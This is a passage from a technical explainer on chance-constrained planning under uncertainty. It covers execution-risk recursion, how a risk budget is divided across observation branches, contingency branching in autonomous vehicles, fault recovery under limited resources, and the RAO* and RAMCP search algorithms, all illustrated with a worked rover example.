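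Here er(b, π) is the execution risk from belief b under policy π. If the agent is safe now, it takes the action that π prescribes and then makes some observation o, which leads to a new belief b_o. Its chance of surviving from there is 1 − er(b_o, π). The last factor above is the average of these chances over all the observations:

Pr(safe from the next step on | safe now) = Σ Pr(o | safe now) × (1 − er(b_o, π)) = 1 − Σ Pr(o | safe now) × er(b_o, π)

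The second equality holds because the probabilities of the observations add up to one. Substituting this into the first equation and rearranging gives the recursion:

er(b, π) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ Pr(o | safe now) × er(b_o, π)

The execution risk is the immediate risk, r(b), plus the probability of surviving it times the average risk of what follows. At the end of the task nothing follows, so the execution risk is just r(b).

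Suppose the rover first has to drive down a ramp from its lander, with a 0.2% chance of falling off that is independent of the ground on the slope. It then reads its sensor and crosses as before. The recursion gives 0.2% + 0.998 × 0.794%, or 0.992%, so the plan just fits within the 1% budget. This result is exact if the model is right, and the planner gets it without Boole's inequality.

Chance constraints are still used to limit risk. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) lists them as one of the three main approaches to risk-averse planning and cites Santana and colleagues for them. The other two are planning against a set of probability distributions and optimising a measure of risk, such as the average over the worst outcomes.

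### Why the belief has to assume survival

The recursion averages over the observations that the agent would make if it were still safe, so the beliefs that follow must also assume that it is safe. Before each action, the planner sets the probability of every failed state to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − r(b) so that they add up to one. It then updates this safe belief with Bayes' theorem. *Approximability of constant-horizon constrained POMDP* justifies this step by pointing out that an agent that had already failed could not have taken the next action.

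Suppose a rover makes two fast crossings of the same slope with its sensor off. The first crossing has a 2.45% chance of failure. Most failures happen on loose ground, so if the rover survives, its belief that the ground is loose falls from 10% to 8.2%. The second crossing then has a 2.10% chance of failure, and the total risk is 2.45% + 0.9755 × 2.10%, or 4.50%.

A planner that skipped this step would overestimate the risk. If it left the tipped-over rover in its belief, it would count the first failure again at the second crossing and estimate the risk at 6.84%. If it removed the tipped-over rover but kept the probability of loose ground at 10%, the estimate would be 4.84%.

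Assuming survival complicates planning, however. As Zhitnikov and Indelman point out, the planner usually averages the reward over everything that may happen, including failures, but averages the risk only over what may happen to an agent that is still safe. The same observation can therefore have different probabilities in the reward and risk calculations. Taken literally, this would require two trees of beliefs and one policy consistent across both. Zhitnikov and Indelman instead build a single tree and give each sampled observation a different weight when they compute the risk. Ayton and Williams, whose agent can see the state, end the mission at the first failure, partly because they would otherwise have to specify how an agent should act after it has failed.

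### Failures with a hidden common cause

The difference between 4.50% and 4.84% is small, but it grows with the number of crossings. Suppose the rover has to cross the same slope fast 20 times with its sensor off. Each crossing on its own has a 2.45% chance of failure, so Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 49% on the total risk. The total would be 39% if the failures were independent, but the exact figure is 18.5%.

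The failures are linked because every crossing is on the same ground. The rover has a 98.8% chance of tipping over during the 20 crossings on loose ground and a 9.5% chance on firm ground, so the total is 0.1 × 98.8% + 0.9 × 9.5%. Loose ground would cause many failures if the rover could keep going, but only the first one counts. The recursion gives the same total one crossing at a time, because the belief that the ground is loose falls with each crossing the rover survives.

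| Crossing | Belief in loose ground beforehand | Risk of this crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 10% | 2.45% |
| 2nd | 8.2% | 2.10% |
| 6th | 3.6% | 1.20% |
| 11th | 1.2% | 0.74% |
| 20th | 0.2% | 0.53% |

One "firm" reading from the sensor is about as informative as surviving ten crossings, and getting it is much safer. Either one leaves the agent with a 1.2% belief that the ground is loose.

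With a budget of 20%, Boole's inequality would permit eight crossings, while the exact calculation would permit 23. Zhitnikov and Indelman object to chance constraints partly because the probability of surviving a plan is the product of one factor per step, so a fixed limit becomes harder to meet as the plan gets longer. This also happens on the slope, but the factors rise from 97.55% at the first crossing to 99.47% at the last, so the product falls more slowly than it would if the failures were independent.

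A hidden common cause has the opposite effect when the mission fails only if several things go wrong together. Suppose two rovers cross the slope fast, side by side, and the mission can continue as long as one of them gets across. If their failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.0245², or 0.06%. Because they share the ground, the chance is 0.9 × 0.005² + 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.40%, almost seven times as much. A planner that assumes independence would take more risk than its budget allows.

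### What a branch may spend

The recursion also shows how much risk one branch can take, given what the others use. Suppose the execution risk at some belief must not exceed Δ. Writing pᵢ for the probability of observation i, given that the agent is safe, and erᵢ for the execution risk that follows it, the requirement is

r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ pⱼ erⱼ ≤ Δ

Solving for the risk of one branch i gives

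erᵢ ≤ (1 / pᵢ) × [ (Δ − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)) − Σ pⱼ erⱼ ]

where the sum now runs over all the branches except i. The planner subtracts the immediate risk from the limit and divides by the chance of surviving it, which gives the average risk that the branches may run. It then subtracts what the other branches use. Finally, it divides by the probability of branch i, because that branch only uses up risk when the agent reaches it.

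On the slope, without the ramp, going fast after "firm" uses 0.605 percentage points of the budget. The conditional risk in the "loose" branch can therefore be at most (1% − 0.605%) / 0.18, or 2.19%. A slow crossing, at 1.05%, is within this limit, but a fast one, at 10.25%, is far above it. With the ramp, the average risk allowed afterwards falls to 0.8% / 0.998, or 0.802%, and the limit for the "loose" branch falls to 1.09%, just above the 1.05% risk of a slow crossing.

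The risk limit on one branch depends on the plans for all the others. In an ordinary POMDP, the planner can find the best action for each belief without considering the rest of the tree. Ayton and Williams explain that this is not possible under a chance constraint, because the best action in one situation depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. The risk that the other branches will use also cannot be computed until the planner has planned for them, so search algorithms start with optimistic estimates.

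### Branches compared with time steps

An agent goes through every time step, but it follows only one branch. The shares of time steps therefore count in full, while a planner that divides risk among branches weights each share by the probability of reaching that branch. At the start of a task with no immediate risk, the requirement is

p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ ≤ Δ

where Δᵢ is the conditional risk that branch i may run. A planner that treated the rover's two branches like two time steps would add 0.74% and 1.05%, get 1.79% and wrongly reject the best plan. Weighting the branches also involves no approximation, because the rover gets only one reading and so cannot fail both after "firm" and after "loose".

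*Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) combines both kinds of division in a single sum for agents that can see the state. For each state and step, the chance of failing there is multiplied by the probability of reaching that state without an earlier failure, and the total risk is the sum of these products. This total is linear in the probabilities of reaching each state and taking each action there, so a standard linear solver can handle the constraint.

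If the other branches were free of risk, a branch with probability q could carry a conditional risk of up to Δ / q. With the 1% budget, this limit is 1.2% for the "firm" branch and 5.6% for the "loose" one. The planner can therefore allow more dangerous actions in less likely branches.

A branch's probability scales its expected reward and its risk by the same factor, so it cancels out of the extra reward per unit of extra risk. The planner therefore shouldn't save its budget for branches just because they are unlikely. After "firm", going fast instead of slowly adds 4 to the reward and 0.61 percentage points to the conditional risk, or 6.5 per point. After "loose", it adds the same 4 to the reward but 9.2 points to the risk, or 0.43 per point. The planner should use the budget for a fast crossing after "firm" first, even if "loose" were the more common reading.

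Self-driving cars can use the same weighting while their beliefs change. *RACP* (2024) plans a lane change next to a driver who may keep a steady speed, slow down or change lanes too. It weights the chance of a collision in each case by the car's current belief in that case, and limits the total to 5%. As the car watches the other driver, its belief in a dangerous lane change falls, and so does the weight of the collisions this would cause. Without belief updates, the car still completed the manoeuvre safely in every experiment, but drove more cautiously. Only a planner that used a single plan and a maximum-likelihood estimate of the other driver's behaviour exceeded the risk limit. The rover would make a similar mistake if it went fast with its sensor off because the ground is probably firm.

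### Using the remainder with a coin

The best plan for a rover that always acts the same way after the same reading leaves 0.206 percentage points of its budget unused. Going fast after "loose" as well would take another 1.656 points, which is more than remains. A rover that can choose at random could go fast after "loose" with probability 0.206 / 1.656, or 12.4%, and slowly otherwise. This uses the whole budget and raises the expected value from 9.28 to 9.37.

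Tossing the coin adds much less value with the sensor on. Without the sensor, randomising raised the value from 6 to 7.31, because the rover's only other permitted option was to cross slowly on every kind of ground. With the sensor, the rover already goes fast most of the time, and the coin helps only in the less common branch, where extra risk adds the least value.

Randomising also makes the planner's calculation easier. When failure ends the mission and the agent can see the state, a planner can find the best randomised policy in polynomial time, whereas Ayton and Williams cite a proof that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete. *Approximability of constant-horizon constrained POMDP* explains the difficulty by comparing the problem to packing a knapsack. Each sequence of actions and observations has a reward and a risk that the planner can compute without knowing the rest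 of the plan, just as each item has a value and a weight. The planner must choose the combination with the highest total reward that stays within the risk budget. The paper proves that this is NP-hard even for two-step plans and an agent that can see everything.

It nevertheless looks for deterministic plans, arguing that users rarely trust chance in decisions that affect safety. For the rover, this preference lowers expected value by 0.09, less than 1%. The loss can be much larger when a single action uses a large part of the risk budget.

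### Giving up a branch

So far, the planner has made the rover more careful after the more worrying reading. It can also do the opposite. Suppose the budget is 2%, and a "loose" reading suggests that the slope has recently slid and exposed something that the rover can study only by crossing fast. Going fast after both readings is still too risky, at 2.45%, so the planner has to choose which branch gets the fast crossing:

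- fast after "firm", slow after "loose": value 9.28, risk 0.794%
- slow after "firm", fast after "loose": value 4.92 + 0.18V, risk 1.946%

Here V is the value of crossing fast after a "loose" reading. If V is greater than 24.2, the second plan is better. The rover then goes fast after "loose", when the ground has a 50% chance of being loose and the rover has a 10.25% chance of failure. The total risk is within the budget because the rover gets this reading only 18% of the time. The rover also slows down after "firm", when the ground is probably firm, although nothing about that branch has changed.

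Much of this reversal occurs because the rover has to choose one speed or the other. At a value of 24.2, going fast after "loose" gains only about 2 per percentage point of risk, compared with 6.5 after "firm". A rover that could choose its speed at random would therefore keep going fast after "firm" and would go fast after "loose" 73% of the time, for an expected value of 11.67. It would start giving up fast crossings after "firm" only when V rose to about 67. Even so, randomizing would leave the rover with a 7.75% chance of failure after a "loose" reading, nearly four times the risk budget for the whole task.

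Zhitnikov and Indelman give a more extreme example. An agent must stay safe with at least 70% probability, and it may make any of three equally likely observations. Its chance of staying safe is 10% after one of them and 100% after the other two. The average is 70%, so the plan meets the requirement, even though one time in three the agent makes the observation after which it will probably fail. They regard this as a defect of limits that apply only on average.

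If a branch is less likely than the budget, the planner can allow the agent to fail there for certain. Suppose the budget is 1% again and the sensor returns no reading 0.2% of the time, whatever the ground. The plans for the other two branches use 0.792 percentage points, leaving 0.208, which is more than the probability of this third branch. The rover could tip over every time the sensor returns no reading, and the total risk would still be only 0.992%.

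The limit no longer restricts risk in that branch. The planner has no reason to make the rover fail on purpose, but it will choose the action with the highest value, however dangerous. If the rover can only cross fast, cross slowly or stop, the planner will choose to cross fast, at a risk of 2.45%. If the rover could also earn 11 by driving off a cliff and photographing the rock layers on the way down, the planner would choose that.

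## Acting before the contingencies can be told apart

In the examples so far, the rover read its sensor before it moved, but an agent often has to act before the evidence arrives. Suppose the sensor only works in contact with the slope, so the rover gets its reading partway across. Until then, it must drive the same way whether the ground is firm or loose. This shared first part of the plan ends at the branching time, when the plan divides according to what the rover has observed.

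Suppose also that value and risk build up in proportion to the distance driven, and that the reading arrives halfway. If the rover drives the first half slowly and then follows the best plan found earlier, the value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9.28, or 7.64, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.29% + 0.5 × 0.794%, or 0.542%. A fast first half would carry a risk of 1.225%, which exceeds the 1% budget even if the rover stops as soon as it gets the reading.

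The slow start leaves 0.458 percentage points of the budget unused. The rover could use them to drive fast over 21% of the slope before the reading, which would raise the value to 8.49. Speeding up this early gains 1.9 per percentage point of risk, compared with 6.5 after a "firm" reading and 0.43 after a "loose" one. It gains less than speeding up after a "firm" reading because the rover also drives fast when the ground is loose. If the reading arrived within the first 12.4% of the slope, the rover could drive fast until then and still follow the best plan afterwards.

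### Branching time in automated driving

An autonomous car at a junction has the same problem when it cannot tell whether another driver intends to turn or go straight. *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) presented an early planner that computes several contingency paths for such cases. A recent review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), divides the field into reactive safety, where the contingency is already known, and proactive safety, where the car must still allow for several.

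Many of the proactive methods use branching predictive control. The car plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. It computes one trajectory for each predicted behaviour of the other road users, but all the trajectories must have the same steering and acceleration until the branching time. This constraint is Rockafellar and Wets's rule for indistinguishable scenarios, which *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) applies to predictions of traffic.

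These planners usually assume that the car will have identified the other driver's intention by the branching time, so each later branch guards against only one behaviour. Each of the rover's branches, however, still allows for both kinds of ground in case the reading is wrong.

A planner underestimates the risk if it assumes a branching time that is too early. Suppose the rover's sensor is right only 70% of the time when the rover first touches the slope, and the rover goes fast if the reading is "firm" and slowly if it is "loose". A planner that treated this first reading as certain would calculate a risk of 0.65%. The true risk would be 1.08%, which is over the budget, because the rover would go fast on loose ground in 3% of all cases. In traffic, a car that commits too early may also be moving too fast to brake in time once it detects the error.

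One way to estimate the branching time is to simulate how the agent's belief would develop in each contingency. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) measure the remaining uncertainty by normalised entropy, which is 1 when all possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. They find when entropy first falls below a threshold in each contingency and use the latest of these times as the estimate.

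With its usual sensor and an entropy threshold of 0.1, the rover would need one correct reading on firm ground, which lowers the entropy from 0.47 to 0.095. On loose ground it would need three. The first "loose" reading makes firm and loose ground equally likely, raising the entropy to 1. The second lowers it to 0.47 and the third to 0.095, so the branching time is the third reading. This estimate assumes that the readings are typical of the ground, just as the estimate for a car assumes that other drivers behave as predicted.

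*RACP* measures the effect of the branching time at a simulated T-junction with two other vehicles, using 100 runs for each branching time from 0.2 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.2. The highest risk in any run rose as the branching time became shorter. At 2 seconds or less, the planner could not find a plan within the 5% risk limit, so the car carried out the least risky plan it could physically follow. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. The limit applies to the worst single moment, so it is not a risk budget for the whole drive.

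Above that threshold, the exact time mattered little, because the car kept updating its belief and replanning. It covered 91.3 metres on average with a fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds, and 91.7 metres when given the correct branching time in hindsight. An entropy rule like the one above was slightly more cautious, averaging 89.9 metres. A planner that considers only the most likely behaviour in effect branches immediately. In *RACP*'s three test scenarios, such a planner had collision rates of 2.7% to 3.9%, while the contingency planner had no collisions.

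### Waiting too long

Waiting for certainty can also leave the car without a workable plan. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic et al., 2025) describes a car at an intersection that needs 1.7 seconds to become sure enough of what other road users will do. One of its planned branches has it move ahead and another has it hold back, but it can keep both open for only 0.9 seconds. After that, it can no longer accelerate or brake hard enough to follow one of them.

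Their planner calculates this latest possible branching time from driving corridors, which are the positions the car can reach at each moment without hitting anyone if a given prediction holds. If the corridors separate too soon, the planner replaces the more ambitious corridor with a more cautious one that leaves time to wait. If there is no such alternative, the car has to branch early. Bouzidi and colleagues compared several planners in 100 simulated merges with three other vehicles.

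| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest prediction only | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| One plan for four predictions, no branching | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Branching, without a check on the latest branching time | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Branching, with the check | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Planning for several predictions eliminated the collisions, and branching made the car less likely to give up. The check made a difference of only two merges, which could be chance. A separate intersection test with twelve other road users gives better evidence for the check, because the planner without it failed to cross safely.

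A single branching time is often too simple, because the car may learn what one road user is doing before it learns about another. Lechardoy and colleagues therefore split the plan in stages. In their main test, a robot has to pass two people crossing a road, one behind the other, and each may do one of two things, which gives four combinations. The plan starts with the same actions for all four. When the robot learns the first person's intention, the plan splits into two branches, each covering two combinations. Each branch splits again when the robot learns the second person's intention.

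The robot passed both people safely in 94 of 100 simulations with staged branching and in 66 with a single branching time. Both methods succeeded in 62 simulations, only staged branching in 32, and only the single branching time in four. With a single branching time, the robot tended either to commit before it was sure about the second person or to drive too cautiously. Staged plans failed mostly when the two people were close together and wanted opposite things. Sometimes the robot stopped with no way forward, and sometimes the solver ran out of iterations before finding a safe plan.

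### Dividing the limit over predicted behaviours

A planner can also divide a risk budget over the behaviours it predicts without planning any branches. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, represent another car's future position as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each behaviour, such as turning or going straight. If behaviour k has probability πₖ, they require that

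Pr(collision | behaviour k) ≤ εₖ for every k, and π₁ε₁ + π₂ε₂ + … = ε

where ε is the overall limit. The shares carry the same kind of weights as the branches in the previous section, but one trajectory has to satisfy all the conditions, so the whole plan is shared.

The simplest choice is to set every εₖ equal to ε. Ren and colleagues found that optimising the shares instead improved the plans only minimally, and never gave a workable plan where equal shares had failed to. On the slope with the sensor off, however, the choice of shares determines whether the rover can cross. Equal shares would limit the risk to 1% on firm ground and 1% on loose ground, so the rover would have to stop, because a slow crossing of loose ground carries a 2% risk. Shares of 0.1% for firm ground and 2% for loose ground permit the slow crossing, at a total risk of only 0.29%.

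Ren and colleagues probably saw little benefit because their plans used so little of the budget. In tests on two intersections from a dataset of real traffic, with a limit of 5%, their basic planner violated the constraint in 0.045% of new predictions at one intersection and 0.334% at the other. They had already used Boole's inequality to divide the budget equally over vehicles and time steps, which may largely explain why the rates were so far below the limit. Separating the behaviours still helped a great deal, since no planner found a permissible trajectory when one broad Gaussian described all of the other car's possible positions. The violation rates come from the same prediction model that the planner used, so they don't show how often real drivers would have caused a collision.

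### Gathering evidence, taking care or removing the difference

Before an agent knows which contingency it is in, it can gather evidence, take a cautious action that suits every contingency, or change the situation so that the contingencies no longer require different actions.

Suppose the rover can again read its sensor before it moves, but has only enough power to run the sensor or fix a safety cable to a boulder, not both. Fixing the cable takes time and reduces the value of a fast crossing from 10 to 9. But with the cable, a fast crossing fails 0.6% of the time on either kind of ground.

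| Plan | Expected value | Risk on firm ground | Risk on loose ground | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross slowly | 6 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% |
| Read the sensor, then go fast after "firm" and slowly after "loose" | 9.28 | 0.46% | 3.8% | 0.794% |
| Fix the cable, then go fast | 9 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

All three plans fit the budget, and the sensor plan has the highest value. If the sensor were right only 80% of the time, its plan would be worth 8.96, slightly less than the cable plan, which does not require the rover to know what it is driving on.

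Caution works best when it starts early. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill that may hide a stationary vehicle. The car's target speed is 15 metres per second, at which it needs about 25 metres to stop. Near the crest, visibility is only 15 metres, so the car has to slow to about 11 metres per second to be able to stop within that distance.

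They compared three versions of their planner:

- The first considered only the vehicles it could see, and could not stop in time when the hidden one appeared.
- The second had a safety filter that intervened when the planned path became unsafe. For two seconds the filter did nothing, and then it made the car brake hard whether or not anything was there.
- The third planned for the hidden vehicle from the start. It slowed down gently, and could stop if the vehicle was there.

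The third version looks for the best plan assuming nobody is hidden, but accepts a step only if the car could still brake safely afterwards for every possible hidden road user. It has no risk budget to divide, because it permits no collision with anyone who obeys the traffic rules. The guarantee depends on the car detecting everything in its line of sight, and the simulation has only one lane.

### A separate limit for every fault

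*Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) studies the choice between gathering evidence to tell two possibilities apart and removing the difference between them, when both use up the same limited resource. Its example is a rescue robot 200 metres underground with 14% of its battery left. The robot's sensors suggest either a methane leak or smoke from a fire. It can use 6% of the battery on a gas analysis, or the same amount on opening ventilation doors, after which it can leave through the main shaft in either case. If it does both, it won't reach the surface.

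Each possible fault is a contingency with its own model of what the robot will observe and how the robot's actions will turn out. The robot must eventually commit to a recovery plan from a fixed list. A plan is acceptable for a fault if it works well from the state the robot has reached by then, so the robot's actions can change which plans are acceptable. The robot must commit while every possible fault still has at least one acceptable plan.

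Guo and Wang impose the failure limit under every fault separately. Writing F(θ) for the probability of failure if the true fault is θ, they require

F(θ) ≤ δ for every possible fault θ

A separate limit for each fault is stricter than a risk budget of the same size, which limits only the average risk over the faults. On the slope, a separate 1% limit for each kind of ground would rule out both the slow crossing and the plan with the sensor, leaving only the cable or stopping. The advantage is that the planner doesn't need the probability of each fault. It treats the faults as a small ambiguity set, any member of which may be the true model.

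The resource level determines whether any plan can meet this limit. Guo and Wang define the minimum level as

B\* = the smallest b for which E(b) ≤ δ

where E(b) is the lowest worst-case probability of failure that any method could achieve with resources b. Below this level, the robot can neither learn enough nor make the faults share a recovery plan reliably enough.

When the outcome of every action is predictable for each fault and the robot may never fail, they compute the level exactly. Let C be the set of faults that are still possible and v the robot's current state. Then B\*(C, v) is the smaller of two quantities:

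- the cost of the cheapest recovery plan that is acceptable for every fault in C, if there is one
- the lowest value, over all actions, of max [cost of the action + B\*(C′, v′)], where the maximum covers every outcome the action may have, and C′ and v′ are the remaining faults and the new state after that outcome

Suppose leaving the mine takes 7% of the battery once the doors are open. If the doors stay closed, no single plan works for both faults, and recovery takes 9% for methane and 7% for fire. Analysing the gas first requires 6% + 9%, or 15%, because the robot needs enough battery for the methane recovery in case it finds methane. Opening the doors first requires 6% + 7%, or 13%. The minimum level is therefore 13%, and a robot with 14% can be sure of getting out only if it opens the doors.

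### How much evidence a shared recovery saves

Guo and Wang also prove a lower bound on the evidence that a method must gather to tell two faults apart. They measure this evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how strongly the observations favour the true fault over the other on average, in nats (units based on natural logarithms). One reading from the rover's sensor shifts the odds by a factor of nine, towards the true fault 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time, so it provides 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats, on average.

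Let g be the probability, under the true fault, that the robot stops in a state where both faults share an acceptable recovery. The method must choose an acceptable recovery with probability at least 1 − δ, so it must choose one that suits only the true fault with probability at least 1 − δ − g. If the rival fault were the true one, that same choice would be an error, so its probability could be at most δ. The observations have to account for the difference between these two probabilities, which requires at least

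kl(1 − δ − g, δ), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The bound is zero once g reaches 1 − 2δ. With a failure limit of 5%, it gives the following amounts.

| Probability of ending with a shared recovery | Bound | Evidence required | Readings from the rover's sensor, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | kl(0.95, 0.05) | 2.65 nats | at least 1.5 |
| 50% | kl(0.45, 0.05) | 0.69 nats | at least 0.4 |
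| 90% | kl(0.05, 0.05) | 0 | 0 |

Making a shared recovery available half the time therefore reduces the required evidence by about three quarters. The bound is only a minimum, so a method that gathers this much evidence may still fail too often.

### The planner and its tests

For problems with noisy observations, Guo and Wang propose Risk-Budgeted Compatibility Planning. The planner tracks which faults are still plausible and searches every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. For each plan, it estimates the probability of success and failure under every plausible fault. It discards plans whose probability of failure exceeds the limit under any of these faults, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest probability of success under its worst fault. If no plan remains, it uses a recovery that is acceptable for all the plausible faults or, failing that, the least risky one.

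The planner also has to divide its failure limit between two risks. The chosen plan may go wrong, with probability at most δᵣ, or the planner may have ruled out the true fault, with probability at most δ_c. By Boole's inequality, the total probability of failure is at most δᵣ + δ_c. For example, a designer with a 10% limit could allow 9% for the plan and 1% for ruling out the true fault. This guarantee depends on accurate risk estimates, and it doesn't apply when the planner has to fall back on a recovery that exceeds the limit.

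The planner was tested in two simulated domains with a 10% risk limit. In one, a cluster of computer services has a hidden fault, and the agent can trace the cause or switch to a standby that works whichever service has crashed. In the other, a robot with hidden damage to its sensors, motors or other parts crosses a grid, and it can run checks or take a corridor that is safe with several kinds of damage. Each domain had a predictable version and one with random losses of resources.

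The score measured success under the worst fault across several resource levels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among methods that kept to the limit, the new planner scored higher than its strongest competitor in all four settings, by 0.007 to 0.351. When resources could suddenly disappear, methods that concentrated on diagnosis failed 25% to 40% of the time under the worst fault. A planner that combined success and failure into a single score had the highest success in the grid with random losses, 0.91, but failed 32% of the time under the worst fault.

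To find out where the improvement came from, Guo and Wang removed the actions that make faults share a recovery. Scores fell by 0.12 to 0.34. They then replaced those actions with useless ones that used the same resources but left the faults as incompatible as before, and scores fell by exactly the same amount. The improvement therefore did not come from having more actions to search through or more resources to use.

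This control shows that removing the difference helps when the agent has a suitable action. It cannot show how often such actions are available in real problems, because Guo and Wang built them into both domains. The domains are also small and abstract, and the planner's exhaustive search would become much slower with more actions or a longer horizon. An ordinary POMDP planner could also choose the ventilation doors if its model included them. Guo and Wang acknowledge that existing methods can produce this behaviour, and see their contribution as making the choice explicit and calculating when it is still possible.

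## Algorithms that search for an allocation

With one sensor reading and three actions, the rover has only nine possible plans, so the planner can compare them all. A longer task requires a search. Suppose the rover chooses among three actions ten times and gets one of two readings after each choice. A plan must then specify an action for each of 1,023 situations, so there are 3¹⁰²³ possible plans, a number with 489 digits. There are only 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences of actions and readings.

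In an ordinary POMDP, the planner can treat each situation separately, so its work grows with the smaller of these numbers. A risk budget prevents this because it links the branches. Suppose the rover also had a medium speed, with a 4% chance of failure after a "loose" reading. If the rover crosses slowly after "firm", it uses only 0.10 percentage points of its 1% budget, so the conditional risk after "loose" can be as high as 5.0%, which allows the medium speed. If it crosses fast after "firm", the limit after "loose" falls to 2.19%, which rules out the medium speed.

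Hidden states add a difficulty beyond the NP-hardness that comes with this coupling. According to *Approximability of constant-horizon constrained POMDP*, POMDPs with long horizons are intractable even to approximate, with or without a risk budget. The paper instead considers plans of a fixed length. It converts the limit on the probability of failure into a limit on a cost, and writes the problem as an integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 for an action the plan includes and 0 for one it leaves out. Search algorithms are instead designed to avoid examining most of the plans.

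### RAO\*: searching with optimistic estimates

Santana and colleagues designed RAO\* to find the best deterministic plan for a CC-POMDP. It resembles AO\*, an older search method for problems in which an agent's choices alternate with chance events. The planner builds a tree of beliefs piece by piece and uses two estimates for the parts it has not reached. The estimate of value is never too low, and the estimate of risk is never too high. The search repeats these steps:

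1. Take the plan that currently looks best and find a belief for which it does not yet have an action.
2. Expand that belief. For each action, compute the belief that would follow each possible observation, and give every new belief an optimistic value and risk.
3. Prune every action that would exceed the risk limit even if the optimistic estimates were right.
4. Back up the results. Recompute values and execution risks from the new beliefs to the start of the tree, and choose the best plan that appears to fit the budget.
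5. Stop if that plan is complete. Otherwise, return to step 1.

With the rover's sensor on, the planner might start by assuming a value of 10 and no risk after either reading. It expands the "firm" branch and finds that a fast crossing has a conditional risk of 0.74%, below the 1.22% that this branch could use if the other were free of risk. The best plan now appears to be worth 10, at a total risk of 0.605%. The planner then expands the "loose" branch, where the corresponding limit is 5.6%. A fast crossing there has a risk of 10.25%, so the planner prunes it, along with the three plans that contain it. The best remaining plan is to go fast after "firm" and slowly after "loose", and this plan is complete.

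The optimistic estimates ensure that a finished search has not missed a better plan. Any plan the planner left unfinished looked worse even with its value overestimated, and any plan it pruned was too risky even with its risk underestimated.

The pruning test uses the formula for how much risk one branch may take, but replaces the execution risk of the other branches with an underestimate, because the planner has not yet worked out their plans. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a planner with a similar test, which prunes a belief once a lower bound on its cost exceeds the admissible cost.

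Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO\* on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents. Moss and colleagues mention a later version, iRAO\*, that handles several agents as well as continuous states and actions. The speed of the search depends on the estimates, and Ayton and Williams point out that good estimates are hard to find when the environment is not well known. In the worst case, the planner has to recompute the best plan whenever it adds to the tree, and may go through every possible plan.

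### Stopping the search early

An agent often has to act before the search has finished. If the rover's planner stopped after expanding only the "firm" branch, it would estimate the risk at 0.605%, because it would still count the "loose" branch as carrying no risk. The true risk could be as high as 18.6%, depending on what the rover did after a "loose" reading.

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which this leads RAO\* to choose a plan that breaks the limit. The risk budget is 2/3, and the agent can see the state. When the search stops, it has not explored one of the states the plan may lead to, and it assumes that state is safe. It therefore counts only the 1/4 chance of reaching a failure it has already found, and estimates the total risk at 1/4. Every deterministic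 plan that starts this way actually has a risk of 3/4.

The example assumes the simplest risk estimate, which counts only immediate risk. A better estimate would reduce the error, but any estimate guaranteed not to be too high can make an unfinished plan look safer than it is. More computing time may not help soon enough, because the search might examine the dangerous state last.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore keep an upper bound on the risk. They study a broader problem, in which a run fails if its total payoff falls below a threshold. For example, one policy might earn 10,000 with probability 1%, and another 100 with probability 99%, with both otherwise earning nothing. Their expected payoffs are 100 and 99, so an agent that maximised expected payoff would choose the first. With a limit on the probability of a low payoff, it would choose the second.

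Their planner, RAMCP, builds on POMCP, a popular method that simulates many possible courses of events and gives more simulations to the actions that look most promising. RAMCP starts by assuming that the agent is certain to fail. Whenever a simulated run succeeds, the planner stores its history of actions and observations and lowers the bound. Writing U(h) for the bound after history h, it works backwards through the stored histories:

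U(h, a) = 1 − Σ Pr(o | h, a) × (1 − U(h, a, o)), and U(h) = the lowest U(h, a) over all actions

The sum runs over the possible observations o. An observation the planner has not explored has a bound of 1, so it counts as certain failure. On the slope, going fast after "firm" would have a bound of 18.6% until the planner had also explored what to do after "loose", so the planner could not treat the unfinished plan as safe.

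To choose an action, the planner builds a small problem from the stored histories and solves it as a linear program. The program covers all the branches at once and returns the randomised plan with the highest expected payoff within the risk limit. It also gives the risk that the plan takes after each possible observation. Once the agent makes an observation, the risk for that observation becomes the limit for the next search.

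If the first search ends with a risk bound of u and the designer's limit is α, the probability of failure is at most the larger of u and α. When u is above α, the planner can report that it has not met the limit, and it switches to the plan with the lowest risk bound.

This guarantee takes a lot of memory and computation when the limit is strict. To prove that a plan has at most a 1% chance of failure, the planner must store successful histories with a total probability of at least 99%. It must also compute an exact belief for each of them, which Chatterjee and colleagues identify as the main obstacle in larger problems. They tested RAMCP on a robot in a maze, where some tasks offered a reward at the risk of a penalty. The largest version had 67,584 states, and the planner had 5 seconds for the first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one. The average payoff generally fell as they tightened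 the limit, but not steadily, because the searches were too short to get close to the best plan.

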